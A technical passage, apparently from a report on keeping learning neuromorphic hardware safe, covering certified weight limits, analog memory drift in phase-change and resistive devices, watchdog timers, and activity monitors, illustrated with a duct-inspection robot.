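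The designer still has to find a safe value for d. Testing a few altered networks isn't enough, because there would be 2²⁵⁶ combinations even if each weight could take only its lowest or highest permitted value. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to calculate the worst case. The method gives each weight an interval around its tested value and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each neuron could produce with any weights in those intervals. An optimizer widens the intervals as far as it can while the worst case still meets a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on stored examples, and a final check certifies the result.

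After that, the device only has to clamp each update to its interval. The guarantee holds whatever data or learning rule produced the update, even if an attacker chose the data. It covers average performance on inputs like the stored examples, and fewer examples require a larger safety margin. Under one of the formulas Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give, 300 examples require a margin of about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. A network with a maximum allowed error rate of 10% would then have to stay below about 3% on those examples, even with the worst permitted weights.

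The calculated ranges become too pessimistic in deep networks, so the method may leave the early layers almost no room to change. This matters less for a robot that freezes those layers anyway. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies a similar method to control policies, where the requirement concerns which actions are safe in each situation. If the original policy fails the requirement, the method stops without certifying any changes.

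Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on conventional image and text networks, and their calculation assumes that a neuron's output never falls when its input rises. Spiking neurons break this assumption over time because they reset after firing. In the first section's example, raising the excitatory weight from 0.50 to 0.53 made the neuron fire and reset one step earlier, so it reached only 0.44 on the third step and no longer fired there. A method for spiking networks would have to treat such spikes as uncertain, and the uncertainty would grow with every step.

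For fixed weights, engineers can already verify the output range of a small spiking network. In *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) converted conventional controllers into spiking ones and used an optimization solver to search for any input that would take the output outside a safe range. They found that accuracy alone is a poor guide to safety. In one example, a double-pendulum controller met its accuracy target with three time steps per decision, but it needed four to guarantee that its output would stay within the safe range.

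A single-pendulum controller with two layers of 25 neurons never passed verification, because its output could leave the required range of −0.781 to −0.543. It could reach −0.295 when the network ran for four steps and −0.491 when it ran for 17. Calculating the output ranges took 0.2 seconds for four steps and 72 minutes for 17. Each result applies only to one set of weights, so the first learning update would invalidate it. To cover every permitted set, the solver would have to treat the weights as unknowns too, which would make a slow calculation much harder.

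### Limiting the speed of change

A cap on change per hour gives other checks time to notice a problem. The simplest version is

|w(t) − w(t − 1 hour)| ≤ c

Limiting how far each weight can move from an earlier value requires the circuit to store that value for every weight. A version that needs less memory gives each neuron an hourly allowance for weight changes. Every write subtracts the size of its change, and when the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks further writes until a timer refills it. Changes that cancel out still count, so noisy learning uses up the allowance sooner.

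The timer has to run from a clock that software cannot adjust. The allowance should start empty after each reset, because otherwise someone could keep resetting the robot to make it learn faster.

Suppose an 8-bit weight covers the range from −1 to just under 1 and may move by one step, about 0.008, per hour. An attacker would need 63 hours of false feedback, instead of a few seconds, to raise it from 0.5 to the maximum. But if 20 inputs spike together, their combined effect can grow by 0.16 an hour and rise from zero to a threshold of 1 in under seven hours. Limiting the total hourly change across all of a neuron's weights would prevent this.

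Limiting how fast weights change doesn't limit how far they eventually move, so many small permitted changes can add up to a harmful one. Gradual damage is also harder to notice, because the robot steers almost the same way today as it did yesterday. The chip therefore also needs a limit on how far each weight can move from its tested value. If that limit is 0.01, the input a neuron receives from 20 spikes in one step can differ by at most 0.2 from what it would be with the tested weights, however long the robot keeps learning.

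The distance limit fails if its reference moves. Suppose the robot saves its weights each night and allows a change of 0.01 from the saved copy the next day. After 30 days, a weight could be 0.3 from the version that engineers tested, without breaking the rule. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid this when a network learns several tasks in turn by requiring each new set of weights to lie within the certified intervals for every earlier task, so the permitted region can only shrink.

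The range allowed for a weight may eventually become too small. If a robot's worn left wheel needs a correction of 0.15 and the limits allow only 0.1, the robot will keep pulling to one side no matter how much it learns. A technician who finds many weights at their limits should replace the wheel or test a new reference before widening the limits, because poisoned feedback could also have pushed the weights there.

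## Why analog and memristive synapses change after learning stops

Some chips store weights in analog devices whose electrical properties change by themselves, so blocking every write doesn't keep the network as it was when it passed its tests. The freezes and limits described so far depend on each weight keeping its value until something writes a new one. Digital memory meets this condition, apart from the occasional bit flip.

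### How a conductance stores a weight

A memristive device keeps a conductance set by earlier electrical pulses. Conductance measures how easily current flows, so a voltage V across a device with conductance G produces a current G·V. If several devices feed the same wire, their currents add up. For example, a 0.2-volt spike arriving at two such devices, of 20 and 30 microsiemens, produces 4 + 6 = 10 microamperes. *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* describes how a grid of these devices, called a crossbar, multiplies inputs (the voltages) by weights (the conductances) and sums the results in one step.

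Every conductance in an analog cell's range stands for a different weight, so any shift changes the result. A digital cell can tolerate a small shift because its few states are far apart.

### Drift in phase-change memory

Phase-change memory (PCM) uses a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass. A short, strong pulse melts a small region, which cools into glass, and a gentler pulse crystallizes it again. The size of the glassy region sets the conductance. After the pulse, the atoms in the new glass keep settling into more stable positions, and the conductance falls:

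G(t) = G₀·(t/t₀)^(−ν)

After programming, the conductance of a phase-change memory device drifts as G(t) = G₀(t/t₀)^(−ν), where G₀ is the conductance at time t₀ after programming and the drift exponent ν sets how fast it falls. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, measured an average ν of about 0.06 on a fabricated chip. At that rate, the conductance one year (about 31.6 million seconds) after programming is (31.6 million)^(−0.06), or 35%, of its value at one second. With ν = 0.05 it would be 42%.

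The neuron from the first section, with a weight of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, fires on the third step under constant input. If its weight faded to 35%, it would fire on the eighth.

Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022) report in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* that ν varies from device to device and with the conductance. The chip therefore can't fully correct for the fading by multiplying all its results by one number, which would work if every weight faded equally. Suppose two devices start with the same conductance and have exponents of 0.05 and 0.07, a spread chosen for illustration. After a year they keep 42% and 30% of it, so the second is 29% below the first, and it stays 29% below when both are multiplied by the same number.

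This could defeat a safety function. In the earlier example, an obstacle synapse subtracted 0.8 from a motor neuron's potential, and a cap of 0.9 on the opposing synapse just kept the motor off. If the opposing synapse drifts with ν = 0.05 and the obstacle synapse with 0.07, after a year they add 0.38 and subtract 0.24. The difference has grown from 0.10 to 0.14 per step, and the motor starts on the twelfth step. Multiplying both weights by the same factor to restore their original total strength raises the difference to 0.39, and the motor starts on the third step instead.

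Drift is fastest at the start. With ν = 0.06, a device loses 13% between one and ten seconds after programming, and 13% of the remainder by a hundred seconds. If each write restarts the drift, the synapses that learned most recently change most after learning stops. A weight written one second before the freeze loses 49% over the next day, while one written a day before the freeze loses 4%.

Joshi and colleagues measured how drift affects a whole network. They stored its 361,722 weights on the chip, using two PCM devices for each, and read them back repeatedly over a day. Software then used these values to sort images into ten classes. Accuracy was 93.75% after 25 seconds, but without drift correction it dropped to 10%, no better than guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. At the average drift exponent, the weights had shrunk by only about 20% in that time, but the loss compounded because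 each of the network's 32 layers passed a weaker signal to the next.

Larger chips can do better. *Demonstration of Transformer-Based ALBERT Model* (2025) describes a language network that stores 7.1 million weights in 28.3 million PCM devices on a fabricated chip. The network lost about 5% accuracy over 30 days, or less than 1% with recalibration.

Neither network used spikes or controlled a machine. *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025) comes closer to the duct robot's situation because it tests a control network, though only in simulation. After 48 hours of drift, the network's error had doubled with PCM and grown by half with resistive memory.

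Some devices drift much less. In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) placed a thin conducting film alongside the phase-change material, so that much of the read current bypasses the glassy phase. They built a 10-by-8 array and found a median drift exponent ν of 0.006 across 64 devices. A device with that exponent would, after one year, keep 90% of the conductance it had at one second. *Amorphous phase-change memory alloy with no resistance drift* (2025) reports a material that does not drift at all.

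### Relaxation and noise in resistive memory

Resistive memory (RRAM) stores a weight in a thin insulating film. Ielmini and Pedretti (2025) explain in *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* that a first voltage pulse creates a conducting filament through the film. Later pulses move charged atoms or vacancies to open a gap in the filament, which lowers the conductance, or to close the gap, which raises it again.

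These defects keep moving at random after the pulse ends. *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator* (Falcone, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a fabricated array of 32 devices with a conductance range of 10 to 90 µS. Each device was programmed to within 0.2% of its target. The standard deviation was less than 0.1 µS after programming and 0.6 µS ten minutes later. After an hour the average conductance had fallen by 0.7 µS, although some devices had risen. The size of the fall did not depend on the starting value, so on average the smallest weights shrank by 7% and the largest by less than 1%.

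Other resistive memories change in the opposite direction. *VeRA+* (2026) uses a model, based on device measurements, in which the average conductance rises with the logarithm of time. Retention also varies a lot. Ielmini and Pedretti note that silver filaments generally fade quickly, while *A neuromorphic vision system for open-world visual intelligence* (2026) reports that a hafnium-oxide array held its states for more than 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours). A different type of device, described in *A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance* (2025), seems steadier. The spread of conductances across 100 of these devices on one chip did not change in two months.

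Resistive memory also has random telegraph noise, in which the conductance jumps between two or more levels. Vasileiadis, Mavropoulis and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of random telegraph noise in resistive memories*, attribute the jumps to defects near the filament that capture and release electrons. Brivio, Frascaroli and colleagues (2019), in *Stimulated Ionic Telegraph Noise in Filamentary Memristive Devices*, produced similar jumps by applying trains of pulses, which rearranged the filament itself.

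Falcone and colleagues put the total read noise of devices like theirs at 0.2% to 2% of the target conductance. In tantalum-oxide devices, *Benchmarking Stochasticity behind Reproducibility* found that noise differed by an order of magnitude between devices and between states of the same device. This noise doesn't build up as drift does, but two readings of an unchanged weight can differ. The bit-by-bit comparison used to test a digital freeze would therefore fail on a perfectly frozen analog chip, and a simple hash couldn't verify the chip's weights.

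### Disturbance from reads and from nearby writes

Reading a memristive device applies a voltage across it, as a write does but much more weakly, so a read can also change the cell's state. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) explains that this risk is highest when the read voltage has the same polarity as the write that would change the cell. It also cites an extrapolation that the high-resistance state stays stable for years at read voltages up to 0.35 volts.

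Measurements on a fabricated 40-nanometer chip are consistent with this. In *Characterization and Mitigation of ADC Noise by Reference Tuning in RRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory*, Wei, Wan and colleagues (2025) saw minimal change over 250 seconds at 0.3 volts. When they stressed the cells at 1.3 volts, the shifts were large enough to cut a simulated network's accuracy from 87% to 66%.

A few cells can be far less stable than the average. *A Fully Automated Platform for Evaluating ReRAM Crossbars* (2024) reports cells that switched from high to low resistance after fewer than ten reads. Negative read voltages disturbed the cells less than positive ones did.

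In a spiking network, each input spike reads the synapses it reaches, so spikes keep stressing the weights after learning is frozen. If a spike applies the read voltage for one microsecond, 250 seconds of stress corresponds to 250 million spikes. A synapse that receives 100 spikes a second would receive that many in 29 days, so a robot that stays in the ducts for months needs a longer test. Someone might also disturb cells on purpose, since Sorrentino and colleagues list drift and retention among the properties that can shape attacks.

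Writing one cell can also disturb others. In a simple crossbar, the chip applies part of the write voltage to the cell's row and part to its column. Only that cell receives the full voltage, but the other cells in its row and column are half-selected, meaning they receive part of it. In a 256-by-256 array, one write half-selects 510 other cells.

This is a particular problem when frozen and plastic weights share an array, because every learning update puts some stress on the frozen cells. A plastic synapse that changes 1,000 times an hour would stress the frozen cells in its row 720,000 times in a 30-day month.

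A selector transistor in each cell can disconnect it while the chip writes to its neighbors. In *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026) say that selectors eliminate the disturbance from these writes in large arrays, but they don't report measurements of its size with or without selectors. A cautious designer would also put frozen and plastic weights in separate arrays.

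### Temperature

Heat helps electrons move through the glassy part of a PCM device. That part's conductance is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the activation energy, which sets how sensitive the conductance is to temperature. Syed and colleagues measured an E of 0.29 electronvolts for their phase-change material in its glassy state and 0.10 electronvolts for the film beside it.

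Suppose the duct robot drives past a heating pipe and its chip warms from 20 to 40 °C. The conductance of the glass roughly doubles, while that of a device whose current flows mostly through the film changes by about 29%. Crystalline regions are less sensitive to temperature, so weak and strong weights change by different proportions. Unlike drift, this change largely reverses when the robot cools, so tests at room temperature before and after the trip could miss it.

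Heat can also cause lasting changes. Falcone and colleagues cite a test in which a similar resistive memory drifted by less than 4% over 72 hours at 85 °C.

### Leakage from floating gates and capacitors

Some analog chips store a weight as electric charge. In a floating-gate transistor, the charge sits on an electrode surrounded by insulation and controls how much current the transistor passes. Some of the charge slowly leaks through the insulation. In Brazzini and colleagues' cells, this leakage increased the current, so the weights grew stronger over time, unlike PCM weights, which weaken.

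The cells were fabricated in a 65-nanometer process, and their currents were measured for 60 days at room temperature. An image-recognition network simulated from these measurements started at 93.7% accuracy. One correction, called recalibration, adjusted the network's internal averages. A second correction did the same and also adjusted the voltage used to read the cells.

| Days since programming | Accuracy with recalibration only | Accuracy with recalibration and adjusted read voltage |
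|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.3% | 92.5% |
| 30 | 86.9% | 92.2% |
| 60 | 59.6% | 91.4% |

With recalibration alone, the network lost 7 percentage points in the first month and another 27 in the second, so a short test would have given little warning of the larger loss.

An ordinary capacitor loses its charge much faster because it connects to transistors that never switch off completely. For illustration, a leak of one femtoampere from a 100-femtofarad capacitor changes its voltage by 10 millivolts per second. At that rate, a weight stored as one volt is off by 1% after a second and useless within a minute or so. A chip that stores its weights this way has to keep rewriting them even when it isn't learning.

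### Corrections and their limits

The simplest correction is to rescale the results. Joshi and colleagues periodically read the total current from some of the array's columns at a fixed voltage and compared it with the total just after programming. The ratio gave one correction factor for the whole array. This kept accuracy above 92.6% for a day, but a single factor couldn't correct differences between devices.

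The correction factor also needs protection, because it acts as a weight on everything the array computes. With ν = 0.06, it should reach about 1.6 a day after a first reading at 25 seconds. A circuit could reject values far from the expected curve to prevent software from using the factor to strengthen or silence a whole layer.

Differential pairs store each weight as the difference between two conductances, which lets the chip represent negative weights. A shift that adds the same amount to both devices cancels out. PCM drift reduces each conductance in proportion to its size, so it shrinks the difference, and unequal drift can reverse its sign. If devices of 20 and 19 µS have drift exponents of 0.07 and 0.05, they fall to 6 and 8 µS in a year, and a weight of +1 becomes −2. A sign lock on the learning rule would not prevent this. Joshi and colleagues largely avoid such reversals by setting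 one device of each pair close to zero.

Program-and-verify makes the starting value more accurate. The chip writes a cell, reads it, and repeats until the conductance is close enough to the target. Falcone and colleagues needed an average of 11 pulses to get within 2% and 89 to get within 0.2%. The extra precision was short-lived, because relaxation increased the spread at least sixfold within ten minutes.

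A chip can also refresh its weights by reprogramming them from a digital copy. *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* suggests this for networks that rarely change, but notes that it takes time, makes the network unavailable and wears out the devices. Le Gallo and colleagues allow up to 30 programming steps per weight, so an hourly refresh could use 263,000 pulses per weight each year. Syed and colleagues tested their devices for a million pulses.

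Frequent refreshes have limited benefit because each one restarts the fast early drift. Devices with exponents of 0.05 and 0.07 are 15% apart an hour after programming and 29% apart after a year, so refreshing them every hour would only halve the largest gap. With ν = 0.06, the average weight would also fall by 39% over each hour and jump back up at the refresh, so the chip would still need rescaling.

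Refreshing also conflicts with freezing, because it needs the same write circuit that a freeze is supposed to disable. One compromise is a fixed circuit that writes to the array only from a write-protected digital memory, which neither the learning engine nor ordinary software can control. The digital memory would then hold the frozen network, and the analog array would hold a temporary copy. None of the chips in these studies has such a circuit.

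Recalibration adjusts the digital calculations around the devices without changing the devices themselves. Joshi and colleagues ran 2,600 stored images through the network and updated the averages and variances that each layer uses to normalize its signals. This kept accuracy above 93.5% for a day. The images would take up about 8 megabytes, which is a lot for a small robot. Many spiking networks have no such normalization, so a designer might have to adjust their thresholds instead, which would need separate testing.

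Recalibration can also reintroduce learning. If the robot recalibrated from live sensor data instead of stored recordings, dust on a sensor would change the averages and therefore the robot's behavior, even with every weight frozen. The recordings should be write-protected, and the hardware should limit the size of each adjustment.

### Digital weights with analog neurons

BrainScaleS-2 avoids most of these problems because its weights are digital. However, *The BrainScaleS-2 accelerated neuromorphic system with hybrid plasticity* (Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2022) describes an analog core that has to turn each stored number into a current. That current can differ between circuits and vary with temperature.

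If the stored number should produce a weight of 0.5 but a warm circuit delivers 6% more current, the effective weight is 0.53. This makes the neuron from the first section fire a step early, just as an STDP update did. But here the stored number hasn't changed, so an engineer couldn't detect the error by reading back the weights.

Refreshing the weight would not help, because the stored number is already correct. The chip would need to adjust the analog circuit's settings instead. If its embedded processors did this, the lock would have to block changes to the weights while allowing changes to the settings.

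### Specifying a freeze as a tolerance over time

No analog chip can meet a requirement that its weights never change. A designer can instead specify how much they may change, for how long and under what conditions. Carta, Gignac and colleagues (2024) report a result in roughly this form in *State Independent Low Resistance Drift SiSbTe Phase Change Memory*. They used measurements of their phase-change memory devices to simulate a language network, which lost less than 2% accuracy over more than seven days at 65 °C.

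A specification for the duct robot might read: "From one day to 30 days after programming, at 5 to 40 °C, at least 99.9% of weights stay within 5% of their tested values." The 5% limit should come from the safety analysis, like the permitted distance d in the previous section. If the chip also learns, the combined change from drift and learning has to stay within that distance.

Under the drift law, a device can meet the time limit only if its ν is below about 0.015, so that a weight loses no more than 5% while its age grows 30-fold. A device with ν = 0.06 would reach the 5% limit after 2.4 days. Syed and colleagues' median of 0.006 is low enough, but the specification depends on the fastest-drifting device in a thousand, and an 80-device array is too small to measure that device's drift rate.

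The temperature range is harder to meet. Even with an activation energy of 0.10 electronvolts, a change of less than 4 °C reaches the 5% limit. The specification therefore has to state whether the limit applies before or after correction, and the chip probably needs a temperature sensor. The specification should also set a maximum number of reads, and of writes to neighboring cells, since a busy network may disturb its weights more than an idle one.

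As with learned changes, limits on individual weights aren't enough. The robot should also run its stored test recordings at the start and end of the permitted period, and at both ends of the temperature range. An obstacle stop that works only on a cold, newly programmed chip would fail these tests.

To check that learning is off, an engineer can compare how much the weights change during an idle hour and during an hour of strong learning inputs. It helps to wait until drift has slowed. A week after programming, a device with ν = 0.06 drifts by only about 0.04% in an hour, so a clearly larger change during the hour with inputs suggests that something is writing to the weights or disturbing them. Read noise may hide a small change, but averaging many readings reduces the noise.

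When the permitted time runs out, the robot should refresh or recalibrate its network and repeat the tests, or enter a safe mode. It can't rely on a timer that stops when the power is off, because the devices keep drifting in storage. When it starts up again, it could roughly estimate the age of the weights from a few reference cells programmed at the same time.

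## Watchdog timers and activity monitors

A watchdog timer is meant for failures in which the program around the network stops, where limits on weights don't help. For example, if the duct robot's microcontroller hangs while the wheels are turning, the motor driver may keep applying the last speed it received.

### How a watchdog timer works

Nordic Semiconductor's *WDT*, a chapter from a microcontroller manual, describes a typical watchdog timer. Start-up code writes a starting value into a register and turns on the timer, which counts down on a low-frequency clock. On a 32,768 Hz clock, a starting value of 6,554 gives a timeout of 0.2 seconds. Each service signal from the software returns the counter to its starting value. If the counter runs out, the timer resets the chip, and Nordic notes that nothing can cancel the reset after that point.

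The timer needs its own clock because a counter that runs on the processor's clock stops when that clock stops. Microchip's *Watchdogs* describes a device with two timers. One runs on an independent clock and resets the device directly. The other counts the main clock's cycles or the processor's instructions and reports errors to a separate error controller.

Software cannot change the Nordic timer's settings while the timer is running. But like the lock bits described earlier, the settings become writable again after a reset or after the chip wakes from its off mode, so the start-up code has to start the watchdog first. The timer can also be set to pause while the processor is asleep or halted by a debugger, so the designer should disable both options if the motors could be running at the time.

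Some watchdogs give a warning first. Efinix's *Functional Description* describes a timer that interrupts the software at one limit, so it can try to recover or shut down properly, and sends a hardware signal at a second limit. The duct robot could use the warning to save its recent weights and spike counts for a technician. It shouldn't rely on the warning to stop the wheels, because the software that handles the warning may itself have failed.

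### Simple, windowed and question-and-answer watchdogs

The service signal is often a fixed number. In Microchip's *Loading and Refreshing the Watchdog Timer*, for example, it is always the hexadecimal value AC15DE42. A program stuck in a short loop that writes this value would keep the timer from running out. Stricter types of watchdog require more from the software.

| Type | What the software must do | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
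|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Send a signal before the deadline | The program has stopped | A stuck loop that still sends the signal |
| Windowed | Send the signal neither too early nor too late | A loop that skips its work and finishes too soon | A program that keeps the right pace but calculates wrongly |
| Question-and-answer | Return the right answer to a changing question | A processor that calculates wrongly or skips a step the answer depends on | A program that answers correctly but gives harmful commands |

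If a routine timer interrupt on the microcontroller sends the signal, the neuromorphic chip could fail without triggering the watchdog. The microcontroller should send the signal only after it has read the sensors, received a fresh result from the chip and set the wheel speeds.

### Watchdogs in SpiNNaker

The SpiNNaker chip has watchdogs for its communication ports and for the Monitor Processor, the core that manages the chip. According to Navaridas and colleagues, these watchdogs respond in stages. If a part stops responding, the watchdog first tries a soft reset, which lets the part finish its current exchange of data. If that fails, it uses a hard reset, which restarts the part from its initial state. If that fails too, the watchdog marks the part as faulty so that the Monitor Processor can switch it off. If the Monitor Processor itself fails to recover, the watchdog resets the whole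 chip, and another core takes over as Monitor Processor.

The cores' local memories have no error detection, so a bit flip may crash a program, and resetting that core may erase the state of its neurons. Navaridas and colleagues accept this loss because a large brain simulation can lose a few neurons without much harm. But the duct robot might lose the neurons that recognize obstacles. Its microcontroller would also have to reload the chip's software after every full reset.

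### A harmful controller can report on time

eSi-RISC's *eSi-Watchdog* (2019) spells out the assumption behind the service signal, which is that a crashed program would not write the correct sequence. As the first section noted, a controller can meet this condition while sending unsafe commands.

Suppose false feedback has taught the duct robot to speed up near walls. Every 20 milliseconds, the microcontroller reads the sensors, runs the network, sets the wheel speeds and services the watchdog. Every step finishes on time, so the watchdog doesn't trip, even when the robot hits the wall. A question-and-answer watchdog wouldn't trip either, because it would still receive the right answers. To catch this, the robot needs a monitor that checks what the network is doing.

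### Monitoring spikes

The simplest monitor counts spikes. *Neuromorphic Parameter Estimation for Power Converter Health Monitoring Using Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that monitors a power converter for faults. The network's spike rate was 6.3% while the converter was healthy and jumped to 11.8% in the same cycle as a sudden fault. During gradual wear, it rose from 6.6% to 10.9%. An alarm set at 9% would have detected both, though the wear only late.

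In this case the network was working properly, but the equipment had changed. A similar alarm in the duct robot could result from a damaged network, a dusty sensor or an unfamiliar type of duct.

Monitoring individual neurons can narrow down the cause of a fault. *RescueSNN* (2023) traces continuous firing to a fault in the neuron's reset and permanent silence to a fault in its spike generator. In *Neuron Fault Tolerance in Spiking Neural Networks*, Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues simulated both faults in networks that recognized handwritten digits and gestures. Neurons that fired continuously could reduce accuracy whichever layer they were in, while silent neurons mattered only in the last two layers.

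Their detector gives each neuron a 3-bit counter. The counter rises with each spike the neuron sends and returns to zero with each spike it receives. A healthy neuron needs several input spikes to fire once, so eight output spikes without an input indicate a fault. A single extra transistor then switches the neuron off. The networks tolerated the loss of neurons because the researchers had trained them with random neurons missing. The digit network lost no accuracy when 40% of its last hidden layer was dead.

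The counter can miss a neuron that fires at every time step if an input arrives at least once every seven steps. For such cases, Spyrou and colleagues add a self-test that runs when the network is idle. The counter also detects harmful learning poorly, because a weight in the neuron from the first section would have to rise from 0.5 to about 13 before one input spike caused eight output spikes.

Saha, Amarnath and Chatterjee, in *A Resilience Framework for Synapse Weight Errors and Firing Threshold Perturbations*, use a more sensitive check for networks in resistive memory. For each layer, the check keeps a running total of what the incoming spikes should have added, given the correct weights. It compares this with a second running total, which is what the neurons hold now plus what they have discharged by firing, with older contributions fading at the same rate as the potential.

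After four input spikes, the neuron from the first section should have received 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or 1.7195. Its potential is 0.7195 and it has just discharged 1 by firing, so the totals match. If the weight had changed to 0.53, the potential and discharge would add up to 1.82 instead. The check averages over all the neurons in a layer, so it misses errors that cancel out. It also flags weight changes from learning as errors, so it is most useful for frozen layers. In analog memory, it would need some tolerance for drift and noise.

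Saha and colleagues also tested a spike-rate check on 10,000 simulated chips whose firing thresholds varied. Each chip processed 64 stored images, and the test flagged the chip if its output neurons fired too rarely. It caught 2,139 of the 2,140 bad chips and wrongly flagged 221 of the 7,860 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. If only one chip in 1,000 were bad, instead of about one in five, the test would produce about 28 false alarms for each bad chip it caught.

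Other monitors assess each result as it appears. *On-Line Testing of Neuromorphic Hardware* describes an FPGA prototype in which two small classifiers use spike counts to predict whether the network's answer will be correct. If the prediction is uncertain, the system replays the input.

### Checking weight changes and outputs

A weight-change counter works like the hourly allowance described earlier, but raises an alarm instead of blocking the write. For frozen weights in digital memory, the limit can be zero. For plastic weights, the designer would record how many changes occur during normal learning and set the limit somewhat higher. An unusually low count can also be a warning, because a broken bumper switch may have cut off the feedback. The counter would not detect poisoned feedback that changes weights at the normal rate.

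Output checks come closer to the actual danger. A circuit could reject any wheel speed above a fixed maximum, but a robot can still hit a wall at a permitted speed. The limit should therefore depend on the distance d to the nearest obstacle:

v ≤ √(2a·(d − m))

Here a is how quickly the robot can slow down and m is the gap it should leave. If a is 0.5 meters per second squared and m is 3 centimeters, the robot may travel at no more than 0.1 meters per second when it is 4 centimeters from a wall. A real limit would also have to include reaction time. The check also needs a working distance sensor, preferably a separate one, since dust on a shared sensor would give both the network and the check wrong readings.

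### When silence is normal

An ordinary watchdog registers a failure when it stops receiving signals, but a spiking chip may be silent because nothing is happening. *On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems* (Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues, 2025) notes that spiking neurons are idle most of the time. In a long, straight duct, the robot's chip might send hardly any spikes for a minute even if it is working perfectly.

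The microcontroller can test the chip with an input whose answer is known. *SpikeFI* (2024) suggests replaying small sets of test inputs while a device is idle. *Compact Functional Testing for Neuromorphic Computing Circuits* selects inputs for which the two leading answers have almost the same spike count, because even a small fault can then change the result. About ten such inputs revealed nearly all critical faults.

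The duct robot could run this test every few minutes with its wheels stopped. As in a rollback, the microcontroller should switch plasticity off first and clear the potentials, traces and tags afterward.

Some neuromorphic circuits also have no clock to measure delays. On SpiNNaker's links between chips, the sender waits for the receiver to acknowledge each piece of data. If electrical noise disrupts this exchange, both sides may wait forever because the link has no way to time out. Navaridas and colleagues simulated about a million packets under extreme noise. A conventional link locked up on 1.60% of the packets that noise affected. Their redesigned link never locked up, but it delivered 83% of those packets correctly, compared with 92% for the conventional one. The designer of such a chip has to time its responses from outside, for example with the microcontroller's watchdog clock.

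### A watchdog that needs a signed message

If an attacker controls the software, it can service an ordinary watchdog forever. Xu, Huber and colleagues, in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, describe a system called Cider that prevents this with an authenticated watchdog timer. The timer resets the device after a set period, such as a day, unless it receives a signed ticket from a trusted server:

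1. The device's software gets a random number from the timer.
2. It sends the number to the server with signed evidence of which firmware the device is running.
3. If the server approves, it signs a ticket containing the number and the extra time allowed.
4. The timer checks the ticket and extends the countdown. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old ticket.

If the server refuses, the timer eventually resets the device, and protected start-up code installs approved firmware. Xu and colleagues tested Cider on three ordinary computer boards, with the timer on a separate microcontroller that costs less than $3.

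The duct robot has no link to the server, so it could not get new tickets. Cider has a safe mode for lost connections, in which the device runs protected firmware with its network switched off, but the duct robot would be in that mode almost all the time. If the signing key were stored on the robot, the tickets would give no protection if compromised software could use the key to sign its own.

A docking station at the duct entrance could instead issue one ticket per job, valid for perhaps four hours. This would limit how long compromised firmware could run, although four hours is long enough to do a lot of damage. The ticket would also not stop harmful learning, because the server approves only the firmware, not the learned weights.

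### A response that software cannot block

*GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) presents a design that can work offline. It guarantees that a chosen event will trigger trusted code even if an attacker controls all the other software. The event can be a timer running out, a network message or a signal on one of the chip's pins.

A small circuit monitors the processor's instruction addresses and memory writes. If other software tries to overwrite the program memory, change the event's settings or turn off interrupts, the circuit resets the processor. The trusted code then runs first after the start-up code. The circuit also resets the processor if anything interrupts the trusted code before it finishes. Aliaj and colleagues verified the design with automated proof tools and built it on an FPGA around a simple microcontroller.

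In one example, a high temperature sets off a buzzer. In the duct robot, an obstacle sensor could trigger code that stops the wheels and switches off learning. A timer could also run the weight and output checks at regular intervals, so compromised software could not skip them.

When the trusted code finishes, however, the other software regains control and could restart the wheels. To prevent this, the trusted code would have to keep running or set a hardware lock that keeps the motors off. GAROTA also doesn't protect against physical attacks or check the trusted code for mistakes.

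### Choosing a timeout for the duct robot

The timeout has to be short enough to stop the robot before it hits anything. Suppose the robot travels at up to 0.2 meters per second and normally starts to brake 15 centimeters from an obstacle. In the worst case, the software hangs immediately after servicing the watchdog, just before it would have braked. The timeout T must then satisfy

T ≤ (D − m − v²/2a)/v − t_r

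where D is the 15 centimeters, v is the speed and t_r is the time from the watchdog running out to the motors switching off. With the same braking rate and gap as before, the robot needs 4 centimeters to brake and 3 to spare. That leaves 8 centimeters, or 0.4 seconds.

On the smallest board that Xu and colleagues tested, a normal start-up takes 0.01 seconds. If the new software switches off the motors as soon as it starts, the timeout can be up to 0.39 seconds. If the watchdog's clock may run 10% slow, the timeout should be set to no more than 0.35 seconds.

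The timeout also has to be longer than the slowest normal cycle. XMOS's *Using the watchdog on xcore* suggests a timeout of 120 microseconds for a control loop that takes 100 microseconds. If the duct robot's loop normally takes 20 milliseconds but occasionally takes 60 while saving weights, a timeout of 0.2 seconds is reasonable. Even with the slow clock, the robot would stop within about 9 centimeters.

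No timeout is short enough to make up for a slow restart. With Cider installed and a valid boot ticket, the same small board takes 4.35 seconds to start. D-Robotics, which makes computers for robots, describes a system that waits 5 seconds before restarting so that it can save diagnostic data. If the wheels kept turning during a delay that long, the robot would travel about a meter. The watchdog's output should therefore cut power to the motors directly instead of waiting for the software to restart.

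The same calculation applies to activity monitors. A monitor that counts spikes for a second before raising an alarm would respond too late to prevent this collision, though it might be fast enough to catch gradual changes.

### Reset loops and surviving state

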